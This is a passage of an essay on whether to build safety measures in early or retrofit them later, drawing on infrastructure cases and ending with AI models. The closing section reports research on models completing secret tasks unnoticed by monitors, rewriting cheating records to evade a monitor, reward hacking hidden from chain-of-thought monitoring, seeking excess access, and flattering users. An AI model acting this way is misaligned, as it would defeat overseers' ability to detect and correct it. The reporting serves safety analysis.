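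In San Francisco, equipping a parking space for electric-car charging cost an estimated $920 in new construction and $3,550 as a retrofit, or 3.9 times as much, according to USDN, a network of city sustainability officials. The city's *PEV Infrastructure Cost Effectiveness Report* (2016) explains that electricians working in a finished building have to break and repair walls, run longer conduit and sometimes replace the electrical panel. Permits, inspections and project management also cost more. The gap is smaller in houses, where the car may be parked close to the panel. The Municipal League of Metro St. Louis estimates $380 for an outlet in a new house and $800 to $1,170 in an existing one whose panel has room for another circuit.

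Other sources give similar ratios. The *EV Infrastructure Report* (2019) models several buildings, including an office with 60 parking spaces, and estimates that a retrofit costs almost four times as much per space as early installation. The Department of Energy (2025) says that early installation avoids up to 75% of the retrofit cost, which also implies a ratio of up to four. But much of this evidence comes from a few Californian studies, and most of the figures are estimates prepared by people considering or promoting new codes. The agreement between them is therefore weaker support than it looks.

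Wiring every parking space during construction can cost more than retrofitting some later, even when each retrofit costs four times as much. Suppose drivers will want a charger after ten years and the discount rate is 5%. The $3,550 retrofit then has a present value of about $2,180, and wiring a space early saves money on average only if the chance that it will need a charger is above 42%. If only a third of the spaces will ever need one, it is cheaper to wait and retrofit those.

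Provision can change that result. In an illustrative case, $600 of the $920 pays for conduit and panel capacity, and adding the wiring and outlet later costs $500. Provision then costs less on average than a plain retrofit once the chance of need passes 32%. Even if the need is certain, provision costs slightly less than building in the whole circuit, because the later $500 is worth only about $307 today. But if the conduit and panel capacity cost nearly as much as the finished circuit, the builder might as well install everything.

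Conduit also leaves more room for wrong guesses than many other kinds of advance provision, because the builder doesn't need to know which charger a driver will buy, only roughly how much power it will need and where the car will be parked.

### Who pays and who benefits

The developer of a garage with 100 spaces would pay $92,000 to equip them all at the San Francisco price. If half the spaces need chargers ten years later, equipping them early avoids retrofits that would cost about $109,000 in today's money. But the developer will probably have sold the building by then, so the saving would go to someone else.

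Apartment buildings have a similar problem even without a sale, because the owner pays for the wiring but tenants use it. Atlas Public Policy (2025), a research firm, cites these split incentives as a reason for building codes. It counts more than 200 cities, counties and states with codes that favor electric cars in some way. By December 2024, 12 states and 53 local governments had made such provisions mandatory.

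Disaster protection divides costs and benefits in much the same way. A developer usually owns a building for a few months or years, while the people who later live or work there face the earthquake risk. The National Institute of Building Sciences still calculates that developers, owners, lenders, tenants and the surrounding community all gain on average from its code requirements. A developer's gain presumably depends on buyers paying more for a safer building, but the institute lists the effect of better construction on resale value as an open question. It also asks how people who benefit without paying could reward the owners who pay.

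A code partly solves this problem by making competitors bear the same expense, so a careful developer no longer loses sales to a cheaper one. If developers rarely add a measure voluntarily, that is poor evidence that it costs too much, because they may be comparing only their own expense with their own gain.

### Scrubbers on coal plants

A scrubber removes sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from a coal plant's exhaust. The usual type, which sprays the gas with a mixture of water and crushed limestone, sits between the boiler and the chimney, so an owner can add one without rebuilding the boiler.

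The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) advises engineers that a scrubber at a new plant typically costs 20% to 30% less than an average retrofit. It recommends multiplying the retrofit cost by 0.77 to estimate the cost at a new plant, which means the retrofit costs about 30% more. On a crowded site, crews may have to raise parts of the scrubber above existing equipment, or put it far away and run long ducts to it. Rivers, roads or neighboring units can keep cranes out. For a wet scrubber, the EPA puts the most difficult retrofits at about 70% more than new construction. Retrofits are easier at some sites, for instance where the plant's fans are already strong enough to push the gas through the scrubber.

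A matched comparison gives a similar result. For the National Lime Association's *Flue Gas Desulfurization Technology Evaluation* (2007), the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy priced scrubbers for new and existing 500-megawatt plants burning the same coal. A dry scrubber, which sprays a fine mist of lime that evaporates in the gas, cost $114.1 million at a new plant and $136.9 million as a retrofit, or 20% more. A wet scrubber cost $144.1 million and $168.9 million, or 17% more. But the new plant's wet scrubber price includes $19.7 million for a filter to catch ash, which the retrofit price leaves out because the old plant already has equipment to do this. Excluding the filter raises the retrofit premium to about 36%, or nearly 50% if a share of the engineering and other overheads is also excluded.

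Retrofits also have disadvantages that construction prices don't reflect. Sargent & Lundy assumed that a scrubber would last 30 years at a new plant but only 20 at an old one, and that the old plant would need a few more people to run it. Spreading the capital cost over those lifetimes raises the premium for adding a dry scrubber later from 20% to 27%.

#### Waiting for the price to fall

An owner who waits may get a cheaper scrubber. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, collected cost studies from different years and adjusted them to the same task, removing 90% of the sulfur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant that burns high-sulfur coal. Without that adjustment, a scrubber might have looked cheaper just because it was smaller or did less. They then fitted the formula

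y = a × x⁻ᵇ,

where y is the capital cost, x is the total capacity of the scrubbers installed so far, and a and b are constants that come from the data. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, which they estimated at 0.89. The cost therefore fell by 11% with each doubling of installed capacity. They attribute most of the fall to innovation, including better control of the chemistry, better materials and simpler designs. The estimate uses few data points, and the rate might not continue as the technology matures.

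At that rate, installed capacity would have to grow almost fivefold before a retrofit at a 30% premium cost no more than a scrubber built in at the start. An owner who waits also depends on others to add that capacity. Japanese utilities installed the first modern large scrubbers in the late 1960s, and American companies used them as models. If every owner had waited for the price to fall, it might never have fallen much. Rubin and colleagues cite research in which the strictness of government rules appeared to be a key influence on invention.

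Early buyers also took larger technical risks. A National Academies list of failures includes a 125-megawatt installation in Kansas that was badly corroded and working poorly. The utility planned to replace it with a different kind of scrubber, so it would pay for both the early measure and a retrofit.

Waiting could also lead to a different, cheaper solution. After Congress tightened the rules in 1990, many utilities switched to low-sulfur coal instead of retrofitting scrubbers, according to Power Magazine's *Plant Economics*. New coal plants had less choice, because federal rules published in 1979 effectively required them to have scrubbers, whatever coal they burned. The 1971 rules had let new plants meet the limit by burning cleaner coal.

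But prices don't always fall. ENR's *Backfitting Powerplants to Control Emissions Is Picking Up Steam* reports that scrubbers installed in the mid-1990s cost utilities more than $200 per kilowatt of generating capacity, and that the average later fell to between $150 and $200. Power Magazine's *What's That Scrubber Going to Cost?* reports that the average then rose to $319 in a 2007 survey of 49 projects, up 21% from the survey completed in 2005. Materials and labor had become scarce, and a 2005 federal rule had brought many orders at once. An owner who had waited for a cheaper design would have bought it in an expensive market, much as Washington State did with its culverts.

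The harm from pollution while a plant waits for a cheaper scrubber can easily exceed the savings from the lower price. Sargent & Lundy's figures imply that the dry scrubber at a new plant would cost about $37 million a year to own and run and, if the plant burned medium-sulfur coal, would remove about 50,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year. If each ton does $1,000 of damage, a year without the scrubber saves $37 million and does $50 million of harm, a net loss of $13 million. One doubling of installed capacity would cut the price of the retrofit by about $15 million, so waiting for that saving would be worthwhile only if it arrived in little more than a year.

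The cost of retrofitting a device can depend heavily on where it has to go in the plant. The capital cost of equipment to remove nitrogen oxides fell by 12% with each doubling of capacity, almost the same rate as for scrubbers. But ENR reported that early American retrofits cost about twice the EPA's estimate of $60 to $80 per kilowatt, because the equipment had to go into an awkward part of the gas's path.

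### Nuclear plants and changes during construction

American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 plants and found that the cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even within each of the four standard reactor designs it examined, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

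They then used a federal cost database to compare cost estimates for one type of Westinghouse plant from 1976 to 1987. The basic reactor design stayed the same, but the cost rose rapidly, and 72% of the increase was in indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The database's compilers attributed the increase partly to new safety rules and to rework from "constantly changing designs in response to new requirements". They also mentioned engineers who had too little time to finish drawings before crews needed them, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

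Work on site also slowed. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In a survey of workers from six plants, crews were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. Some of this had little to do with safety, since missing tools and materials accounted for 27% of the lost time.

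To look more closely at causes, they modeled the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. Its cost more than doubled from 1976 to 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to interruptions from safety inspections and quality checks on site. Safety may also have caused some of the other delays and redesigns, so its share of the increase could be higher.

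This analysis has limits as evidence about the cost of late changes. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, and Eash-Gates and colleagues had to use judgment in assigning the increase to causes. They also attribute costs to parts of the plant and types of activity, not to the companies involved. If a reactor supplier changes a drawing, the builder's crews may have to stop, and the builder will charge someone for the lost time. To find out what the change cost, an analyst would have to follow those payments through the contracts.

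Other research suggests that nuclear plants don't always become more expensive with repetition. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a study by Berthélemy and Rangel, which found that standard designs lowered costs in the United States and France, while design innovation raised them. They also cite work that found stable costs in Japan from 1980 to 2011. These results fit the view that changing requirements caused much of the cost increase in America, though the countries differed in many other ways.

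Finishing the design before construction doesn't make safety cheap either. Westinghouse's later AP1000 reactor has a cooling system that relies on natural air flow in an emergency, so operators need to do less. The new layout separates the steel containment vessel from the concrete around it, and each has to support itself. The steel is five times as thick as in the earlier design, and this was the largest reason the containment building's cost rose between 1987 and 2017. The cost model covers only that building, so it leaves out any savings elsewhere in the plant.

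#### Is the middle of a build the worst time?

Suppose a $10 billion plant is half built, and its owner has borrowed $5 billion at 5%. A new requirement that stops work for a year adds $250 million in interest. The owner also waits another year to sell electricity and may have to pay idle crews. Making the same change before construction would have avoided nearly all of this. Eash-Gates and colleagues use "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, so their figures understate the cost of such delays.

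Making the change after the plant opens can also be cheaper than making it halfway through construction. The owner is earning money by then and might fit the new equipment during a planned refueling shutdown. This works for equipment that crews can attach in a few weeks, but much less well for a thicker containment wall or anything in a part of the plant that has become radioactive.

The middle of construction is therefore the worst time for a change that delays the whole site and that crews could easily make later. But a change halfway through may cost little more than one at the design stage if nobody has started building the affected part. The cost depends mostly on whether crews have already built that part and how much other work the change delays.

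The timing of a repair also affects how much harm a fault can do before it's fixed. A half-built reactor without fuel can't release radiation, but one that opens with a known fault puts people at risk until the owner fixes it. A regulator who finds a serious danger during construction may therefore be right to stop the work, even if the same repair would cost less after the plant opens.

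## How to tell whether waiting will lock a design in

A regulator who lets a power plant open with a minor fault assumes that somebody can fix it later. That is usually right when the fix is an attachment, such as a scrubber. But other equipment and people's habits can come to depend so heavily on a design that changing it would cost more than its owner would realistically pay. The fault then goes unfixed and the harm continues.

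Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* defines path dependence as the influence of past outcomes on present ones, over and above current conditions. Lock-in is an extreme case, in which people don't adopt a better alternative because switching costs too much.

### Why switching becomes more expensive

The simplest reason a design gets locked in is that equipment lasts. A company that has paid for an old machine will keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Puffert calls this the least interesting kind of path dependence because it ends when the machine wears out, but a culvert can take 80 years to wear out.

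Some parts also have to match others. Railway wheels must fit the gauge, the distance between the rails. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service, so a gauge can remain in use after all the original equipment has been replaced. A highway agency can wait for an old culvert to wear out and then put in a wider one at little extra cost, but a railway can't change its gauge this way because it almost never replaces all its track and rolling stock together.

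Then there are the people who build around the first design without asking its owner, as Port Angeles did above Peabody Creek.

Waiting reduces the present value of a retrofit only if its price grows more slowly than the discount rate. Suppose a measure costs $1 million to build in and $2 million to retrofit at today's prices. If the retrofit price stays the same for 20 years, its present value at a 5% discount rate is $0.75 million. Waiting is then cheaper even if the measure is certain to be needed, ignoring any harm in the meantime. If the price instead rises by 7% a year as people build around the old design, the retrofit will cost $7.7 million in year 20, which has a present value of $2.9 million. Building the measure in is then cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above about 34%. If no retrofit will be possible at all, the analyst should replace its price with the cost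 of letting the harm continue indefinitely.

### How an early lead can decide the outcome

The modern debate about lock-in began with the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the standard keyboard to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys because the typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was about as good a solution as the designers could have found with their resources, though the problem it solved was temporary.

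The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival typewriters without typebars couldn't jam in this way, and some had a more sensible keyboard. Then touch typing arrived, and people adapted it to Remington's layout from the beginning. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and new typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in offices. Because typists could not easily relearn, manufacturers, who could change their keys cheaply, adopted the layout typists knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

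Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, put this kind of process into a mathematical model. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two designs, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but either design becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In the version that Puffert reproduces, a buyer's favorite is worth 10 at the start and the other design 8, and each gains 1 for every ten earlier adoptions:

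| Earlier adoptions | Value to a buyer who prefers A | Value to a buyer who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 10, B 8 | A 8, B 10 |
| 40 of A, 30 of B | A 14, B 11 | A 12, B 13 |
| 60 of A, 30 of B | A 16, B 11 | A 14, B 13 |

In the last row, even people who prefer B choose A. This happens once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, and from then on its lead can only grow. Until one design gets that far ahead, buyers follow their own tastes, and each adoption is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one.

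If the values rise smoothly between the steps, A's chance of winning when it is d adoptions ahead is (21 + d)/42. That chance is 50% at the start and rises to about 74% if the first ten buyers all happen to prefer A. On average, one design wins after 441 buyers. In a market of a million people, the first few hundred buyers therefore usually determine which design wins, and nobody could have predicted the winner from the tastes of the whole population.

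Neither design is better overall in this example, but Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same tastes and one design is clearly better in the long run. A again starts at 10 and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Every buyer chooses A, without chance playing any part, because each picks the design that is better at the time. If 100 people adopt A, they receive a total value of 1,450, compared with 1,750 if they had all adopted B. A safer design that works badly until people have had practice with it would be in B's position.

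### Did anyone make an avoidable mistake?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that stories like these conflate three different claims, which they called degrees of path dependence.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, a factory owner may choose a power system after taking into account how it will shape the plant for decades. In the second degree, people later regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it. In the third degree, the mistake was avoidable because somebody knew, or could have found out, that another path was better, and there was a practical way to take it.

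Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but argue that the third is rare, because people can make money by correcting an avoidable mistake. The owner of design B could sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the loss from later ones. For B to fail, somebody must know that it is better and yet be unable to profit from that knowledge. They wrote that nobody had convincingly documented such an error persisting in a market.

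The history of video recorders supports them, because Betamax lost its early lead to a format that buyers preferred. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which could record for longer, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months.

The keyboard is also a weaker example than David thought. He cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that such claims rested on dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. Puffert reports a higher estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but agrees that retraining everyone would probably cost more than it gained. Hossain and Morgan's 2009 experiments with laboratory markets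 also found no lasting attachment to an inferior product, according to *Battle of the Keys* (2021) on the history blog Jane Takes On History.

British coal wagons are a better example for the other side. Railways kept using very small ones until the mid-twentieth century. Scott, whose research Puffert summarizes, found that larger modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them or to compensate their owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, which happened only after the government nationalized both the railways and the mines. Puffert thinks this may qualify as third-degree path dependence, depending on whether changing the regulations earlier would have been worth the trouble.

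The argument about profit is weaker for safety measures than for video recorders, because it relies on the people who would gain from a better design being able to pay for it. Buyers of video recorders could, but the people who lost salmon to Washington's culverts had no obvious way to pay a highway department for wider ones. Those culverts are also hard to place among the three degrees. Their designers lacked stream simulation, which suggests the second degree, but they could have built bridges. To call their choice of culverts an avoidable mistake, one would have to show that the fish were worth the price of the bridges.

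### Changing the width of a railway

The world's most common railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from a group of coal mines near Newcastle, England. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with roughly that width on the mines' horse-drawn tramways, and he kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Many engineers today would choose a wider gauge if they were starting again, but they don't think the gain would justify conversion.

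Having several track gauges caused more trouble than having the wrong one. Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* reports that the first line in a region usually used the width its engineer was used to, and later lines matched neighboring ones. One Ohio railway bought a locomotive after another customer canceled the order, reportedly because the railway's promoters liked the whistle, and built its track to fit. Most of the state's lines then adopted the same gauge. By the 1860s, eastern North America had nine gauge regions. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only about 18% of the continent's track without a change of gauge.

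Crews at these breaks had to move the freight to another train or lift each car and change its wheels. According to *The Ties that Bind* (Gross, 2017), people in the 1850s estimated that each break delayed a shipment by a full day.

Most regions converted in the 1870s. The South, which used a five-foot gauge, held out until two large southern lines changed theirs in 1881 and 1885, putting their competitors at a disadvantage. In February 1886 the managers of the remaining southern railways agreed on a date. Traffic stopped on the evening of May 30. Over the next two days, crews converted about 13,000 miles of track by pulling out the spikes along one rail, pushing it three inches inward and spiking it back down. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard for trains to run on both.

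The work was cheap for its size. Gross puts the total at around $1.2 million in dollars of the time, while Puffert's figure of $150 per mile, which includes the trains, implies nearly $2 million. It was still a significant expense for the companies, and the Louisville & Nashville spent the equivalent of 37% of its net income for the year.

The price was low because most of the original cost of a railway went into the roadbed, which could stay as it was. In that respect, rails are an add-on. The direction of the change also mattered, because lightly built narrow-gauge lines often needed a wider and stronger roadbed before they could carry standard trains. Converting one of them cost $7,500 per mile, 50 times the southern figure.

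Agreement between the companies was probably harder to get than labor. A railway that converted alone would only have moved the break in gauge to the other end of its line. The southern companies already belonged to a cartel that fixed freight prices, which gave them a place to negotiate and some assurance of getting their money back. Gross doubts that the conversion would have happened at that time or on that scale without the cartel or a series of mergers. After the conversion, the railways' share of freight from the North rose from 40% to 56% on the shorter routes in Gross's data, and the steamships' share fell. The cartel kept its prices up, so customers gained less than they might have, and Gross found no effect on total shipments.

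Both sides of the debate can use this history. The railways eventually fixed the problem because it was profitable to do so, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. But the problem lasted for decades, and Gross takes the delay and the need for a cartel as evidence that markets can fail in this way. Puffert mostly blames a lack of foresight, because the early builders expected to serve local traffic and saw little reason to match distant lines. But in 1832 an unsigned article in the *American Rail-road Journal* warned that mixed gauges would cause endless transfers and delays. It proposed that everyone adopt an average width, which would have cost almost nothing to agree on at that point.

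Gauge mismatches have lasted much longer in other countries. When Puffert wrote the survey, Spain still had a different gauge from France, and India and Australia had only recently made real progress in standardizing theirs. Their networks had grown large before the value of a common gauge became clear, and in some places different governments owned the lines.

### Acting early where things last longest

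Shalizi and Lecocq (2009), in *Climate change and the economics of targeted mitigation*, applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases. A power plant or transport network commits its users to decades of emissions. Carbon markets, in which companies trade the right to emit, did not give builders the right incentives to avoid this, so Shalizi and Lecocq recommended special programs for places and industries that were quickly building long-lived infrastructure.

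The case for hurrying depends on when the money is spent. *The economics of targeted mitigation in infrastructure* (Lecocq and Shalizi, 2014) reports that about two-thirds of the investment in an infrastructure program is typically made in the first quarter of its operating life. If a network will operate for 40 years, a government that studies the problem for the first ten can influence only about the last third of the spending, which leaves little of the option value that normally favors waiting.

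They also say that the first project can commit a whole program to one technology, so planners should judge it as part of the program. Suppose the cleaner version of a first plant costs an extra $10 million and prevents $5 million of damage. On its own, it loses $5 million. But if 20 later plants copy it, each at an extra cost of $2 million and with the same benefit, all 21 plants together cost an extra $50 million and prevent $105 million of damage.

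Part of Lecocq and Shalizi's argument assumes the policy in place when they first made it, which limited emissions only in developed countries and only until 2012. An investor planning a plant that would run until 2050 had little financial reason to choose a cleaner one. If investors expected a price on all emissions for the whole life of the plant, they would have that reason, and there would be less need for special programs. Lecocq and Shalizi think some need would remain, because a road builder doesn't pay for the emissions of the suburbs that grow up along the road, and because income from avoided emissions arrives over many years while construction has to be paid for at the start.

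If, on the other hand, future governments never restrict emissions, an investor who built the cleaner plant will have spent extra to prepare for a rule that never came, although the public will still have benefited. Lecocq and Shalizi also concede that there is little empirical evidence to use in a cost-benefit analysis of particular projects. Their reasoning shows where delay is most dangerous, but it doesn't show that every early measure there is worth its cost.

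### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early also requires knowing which harms to prevent. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive.

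Collingridge's remedy in the book is to choose technologies that people can correct, and to keep them that way. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. Decision-makers should prefer options whose mistakes show up quickly, do limited damage in the meantime and cost little to fix. They should also avoid depending on one design before they have seen how it behaves.

Several American railways made their gauge easier to correct later. The Erie Railroad, which used a six-foot gauge, laid a third rail along its main line so that trains of both widths could run on it. The company then converted its branch lines on separate schedules and kept using many of its old locomotives until they wore out. In Ohio, the Pennsylvania Railroad handled a gauge difference of an inch and a half by changing the gauge on different parts of its system in half-inch steps, each small enough for trains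 to cross.

Keeping a design correctable usually costs money, as provision does, and that money is wasted if the design never needs correcting. Correctability also doesn't help when the harm is permanent. Making a culvert easy to replace won't bring back a salmon run that has died out. In such cases the builder has to rely on a forecast, however poor, or decide not to build.

### Questions to ask about a particular case

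**How long will the asset last?** A poor design may do little harm if the asset is due for replacement in a few years. But the standard it follows can last much longer, as a railway gauge or a keyboard layout can survive many replacements. It therefore helps to ask whether the next version will have to work with parts of the old one.

**What have other people built around it, and how fast are they adding to it?** A narrow pipe is harder to replace under a town than under an empty field. The faster people are building, the less time an owner can safely wait. If most of the building will happen in the next few years, the time to decide is before it starts, even if the information is poor.

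**Can the owner change it piece by piece?** A highway agency can put up one noise wall and get the full benefit at that spot. A single railway in the middle of the South would have been worse off changing its gauge alone. Where a partial change is useless, the next question is whether an adapter like the Erie's third rail can turn one large change into many small ones.

**Who would have to agree?** A single owner with the money can change a design as soon as the case for it is clear, but multiple owners need a way to share the costs, and those who profit from the old design may refuse. For example, farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects may have to persuade their neighbors first, because chemicals drifting in from nearby fields can make it impossible. Sometimes paying the other owners is enough to get the change made. In the 1860s, two American railways paid a large part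 of the cost of adding a third rail to the Canadian line between them, because they wanted to run their trains through.

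## Which lessons from infrastructure carry over to AI models

An owner may have to keep a culvert for 80 years, but an AI lab usually replaces a model within about two. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can also change it without anyone's permission. In both respects a model is more like the noise wall than the culvert. The comparison changes if the lab has published the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters), because anyone can then keep a copy.

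| Feature | Highway culvert | Model on the lab's servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until renewal | 30 to 80 years | Often one to two years | No fixed end |
| Reach of a fault | One stream | Every user | Every user of every copy |
| Reach of a repair | One stream | Every user | Only those who install it |
| Who has to agree to a change | The owner, and sometimes neighboring landowners | The lab | Everyone who holds a copy |
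| Can engineers identify the part that carries the load? | Yes, from a drawing | Not reliably | Not reliably |

### How long a model lasts and what the next one costs

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted 16 months. OpenAI offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT for 21 months, until February 2026. Nobody knows yet how long the models on sale in late 2026 will last.

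A new release doesn't always mean a new base model, because a lab can apply new post-training to an old base. Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, is better evidence of how often a lab trains a new base. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published the record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If each came from its own pretraining run, Anthropic was making a new base model every month or two, but some of them may share a base.

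Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Some of these models were among the most capable at the time. A few of the 2026 models may have used more, and someone replying to the post guessed that the largest did.

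A run at Kaplan's upper limit of 10²⁶ operations would cost an estimated $200 million, about as much as removing six of the fish barriers on State Route 16. The estimate is based on the small base models that Tice and colleagues trained, which each took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip for roughly 2 × 10²² operations. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take 100 million hours, and the estimate assumes a price of $2 an hour. Newer chips would lower the figure, while staff, experiments and failed runs would add to it.

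### Why a short life can favor waiting

Suppose a fault does $1 million of harm a month, and removing it costs $20 million and takes two months. On a bridge with 40 years left, the repair would prevent harm with a present value of about $200 million at a 5% discount rate, so the owner should make it. On a model that a lab will replace in eight months, the repair would prevent only $6 million of harm. The lab would do better to fix the fault in the successor, where it pays only the incremental cost. But users still suffer $8 million of harm in the meantime, which the lab could have avoided by building the fix into the original model.

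A lab can also learn about a model before most customers have it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes an early internal pilot of its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which the most concerning behavior appeared in complex internal work rather than in the company's tests. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalized such behavior, including attempts to gain more access than the model's job allowed. A highway department can't open a road to its own staff for a few weeks and then move it. The pilot carried some risk too, since Anthropic admits it didn't know how risky the model was when the pilot began.

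Some faults can be reversed within days of release. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and it began restoring the previous version three days after finishing the rollout. Keeping the old version available was a low-cost way to prepare for faults found after release.

But a short life also removes one of the usual reasons to wait, which is that unspent money can grow in the meantime. In the earlier worked example, with a retrofit at five times the early price, the break-even probability was 53% after a 20-year delay. After a one-year delay it is only 21%. A lab that waits has to benefit in some other way, for example by learning which measures it needs, or because better algorithms make the next training run cheaper.

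Leaving a repair for the next model also depends on that model arriving on time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs set limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but had reservations about using loss as the measure. If labs adopted such limits, existing models would presumably stay in service longer, and a repair planned for the next model might have to wait, as Washington's culverts do when a highway project is delayed.

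### Faults that reach everyone, and copies nobody can recall

A fault in a popular model reaches all its users on the same day, whereas a badly designed culvert blocks only one stream. If a model handles 100 million conversations a day and a fault causes harm in one of every million, 100 people are harmed each day. With that many cases on the first day, the lab could notice the fault quickly, while deaths on a single stretch of Swedish road took years to form a pattern. But somebody has to recognize the cases as harm, and a user may never find out that a model has given a false answer or skipped part of a job.

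Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it can no longer repair every copy. It can release a corrected version, but people may ignore it. Even restricted sharing can have this result. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

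A lab that has published a model's weights can't retrofit every copy, so its break-even formula has to count the harm that continues until people stop using the old version, not just the price of the retrofit. Most users may soon move to something better, but those who want the model because it lacks a safeguard have the most reason to keep it. A lab that intends to publish weights therefore has a much stronger case for doing safety work before release than one that keeps the model on its own servers.

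Unlike a bridge, an AI model could also make correction harder by acting to prevent it. The Anthropic report considers whether a model might hide its goals, undermine safety research or tamper with the training data of later models. Anthropic judges the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, although higher than for earlier models. One test measures how often a model can complete a secret task alongside its assigned one without a monitor noticing. When the models wrote out long reasoning, previous models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%.

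Anthropic also took records of models cheating in training, which its monitor reliably caught, and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look more innocent. After one attempt, every case still scored high enough that the company would treat it as a severe issue. After up to ten rounds of rewriting with access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% no longer did. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard on the monitor, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. The results suggest that a lab shouldn't assume it will find faults as easily in a more capable model, though they don't show that a model has resisted correction. If a lab doesn't find a fault, it won't fix it in the successor either.

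### When training penalizes the wrong thing

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that this can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Sometimes the model earns a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the grader lowers the score when the written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

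In October 2026, Google described a case of this in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

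If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2). A similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning showed no such drop in how often shortcuts were mentioned, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

The fault occurred in a small run that was "not part of any production model", so Google didn't have to retrain or patch a released model. Google kept the run and later analyzed it to estimate the effect of this kind of mistake. The case therefore shows the damage clearly, but not how much it would cost to repair.

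Anthropic and OpenAI made related mistakes in models that they did release. A technical error at Anthropic let scoring code see the written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes covered office work, operating a computer through its screen, and some science and engineering problems. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the model's reasoning. It judged that its errors posed no significant safety risk in a model of this ability. By the time it reported them, the model was in heavy use inside the company and available to a small group of customers.

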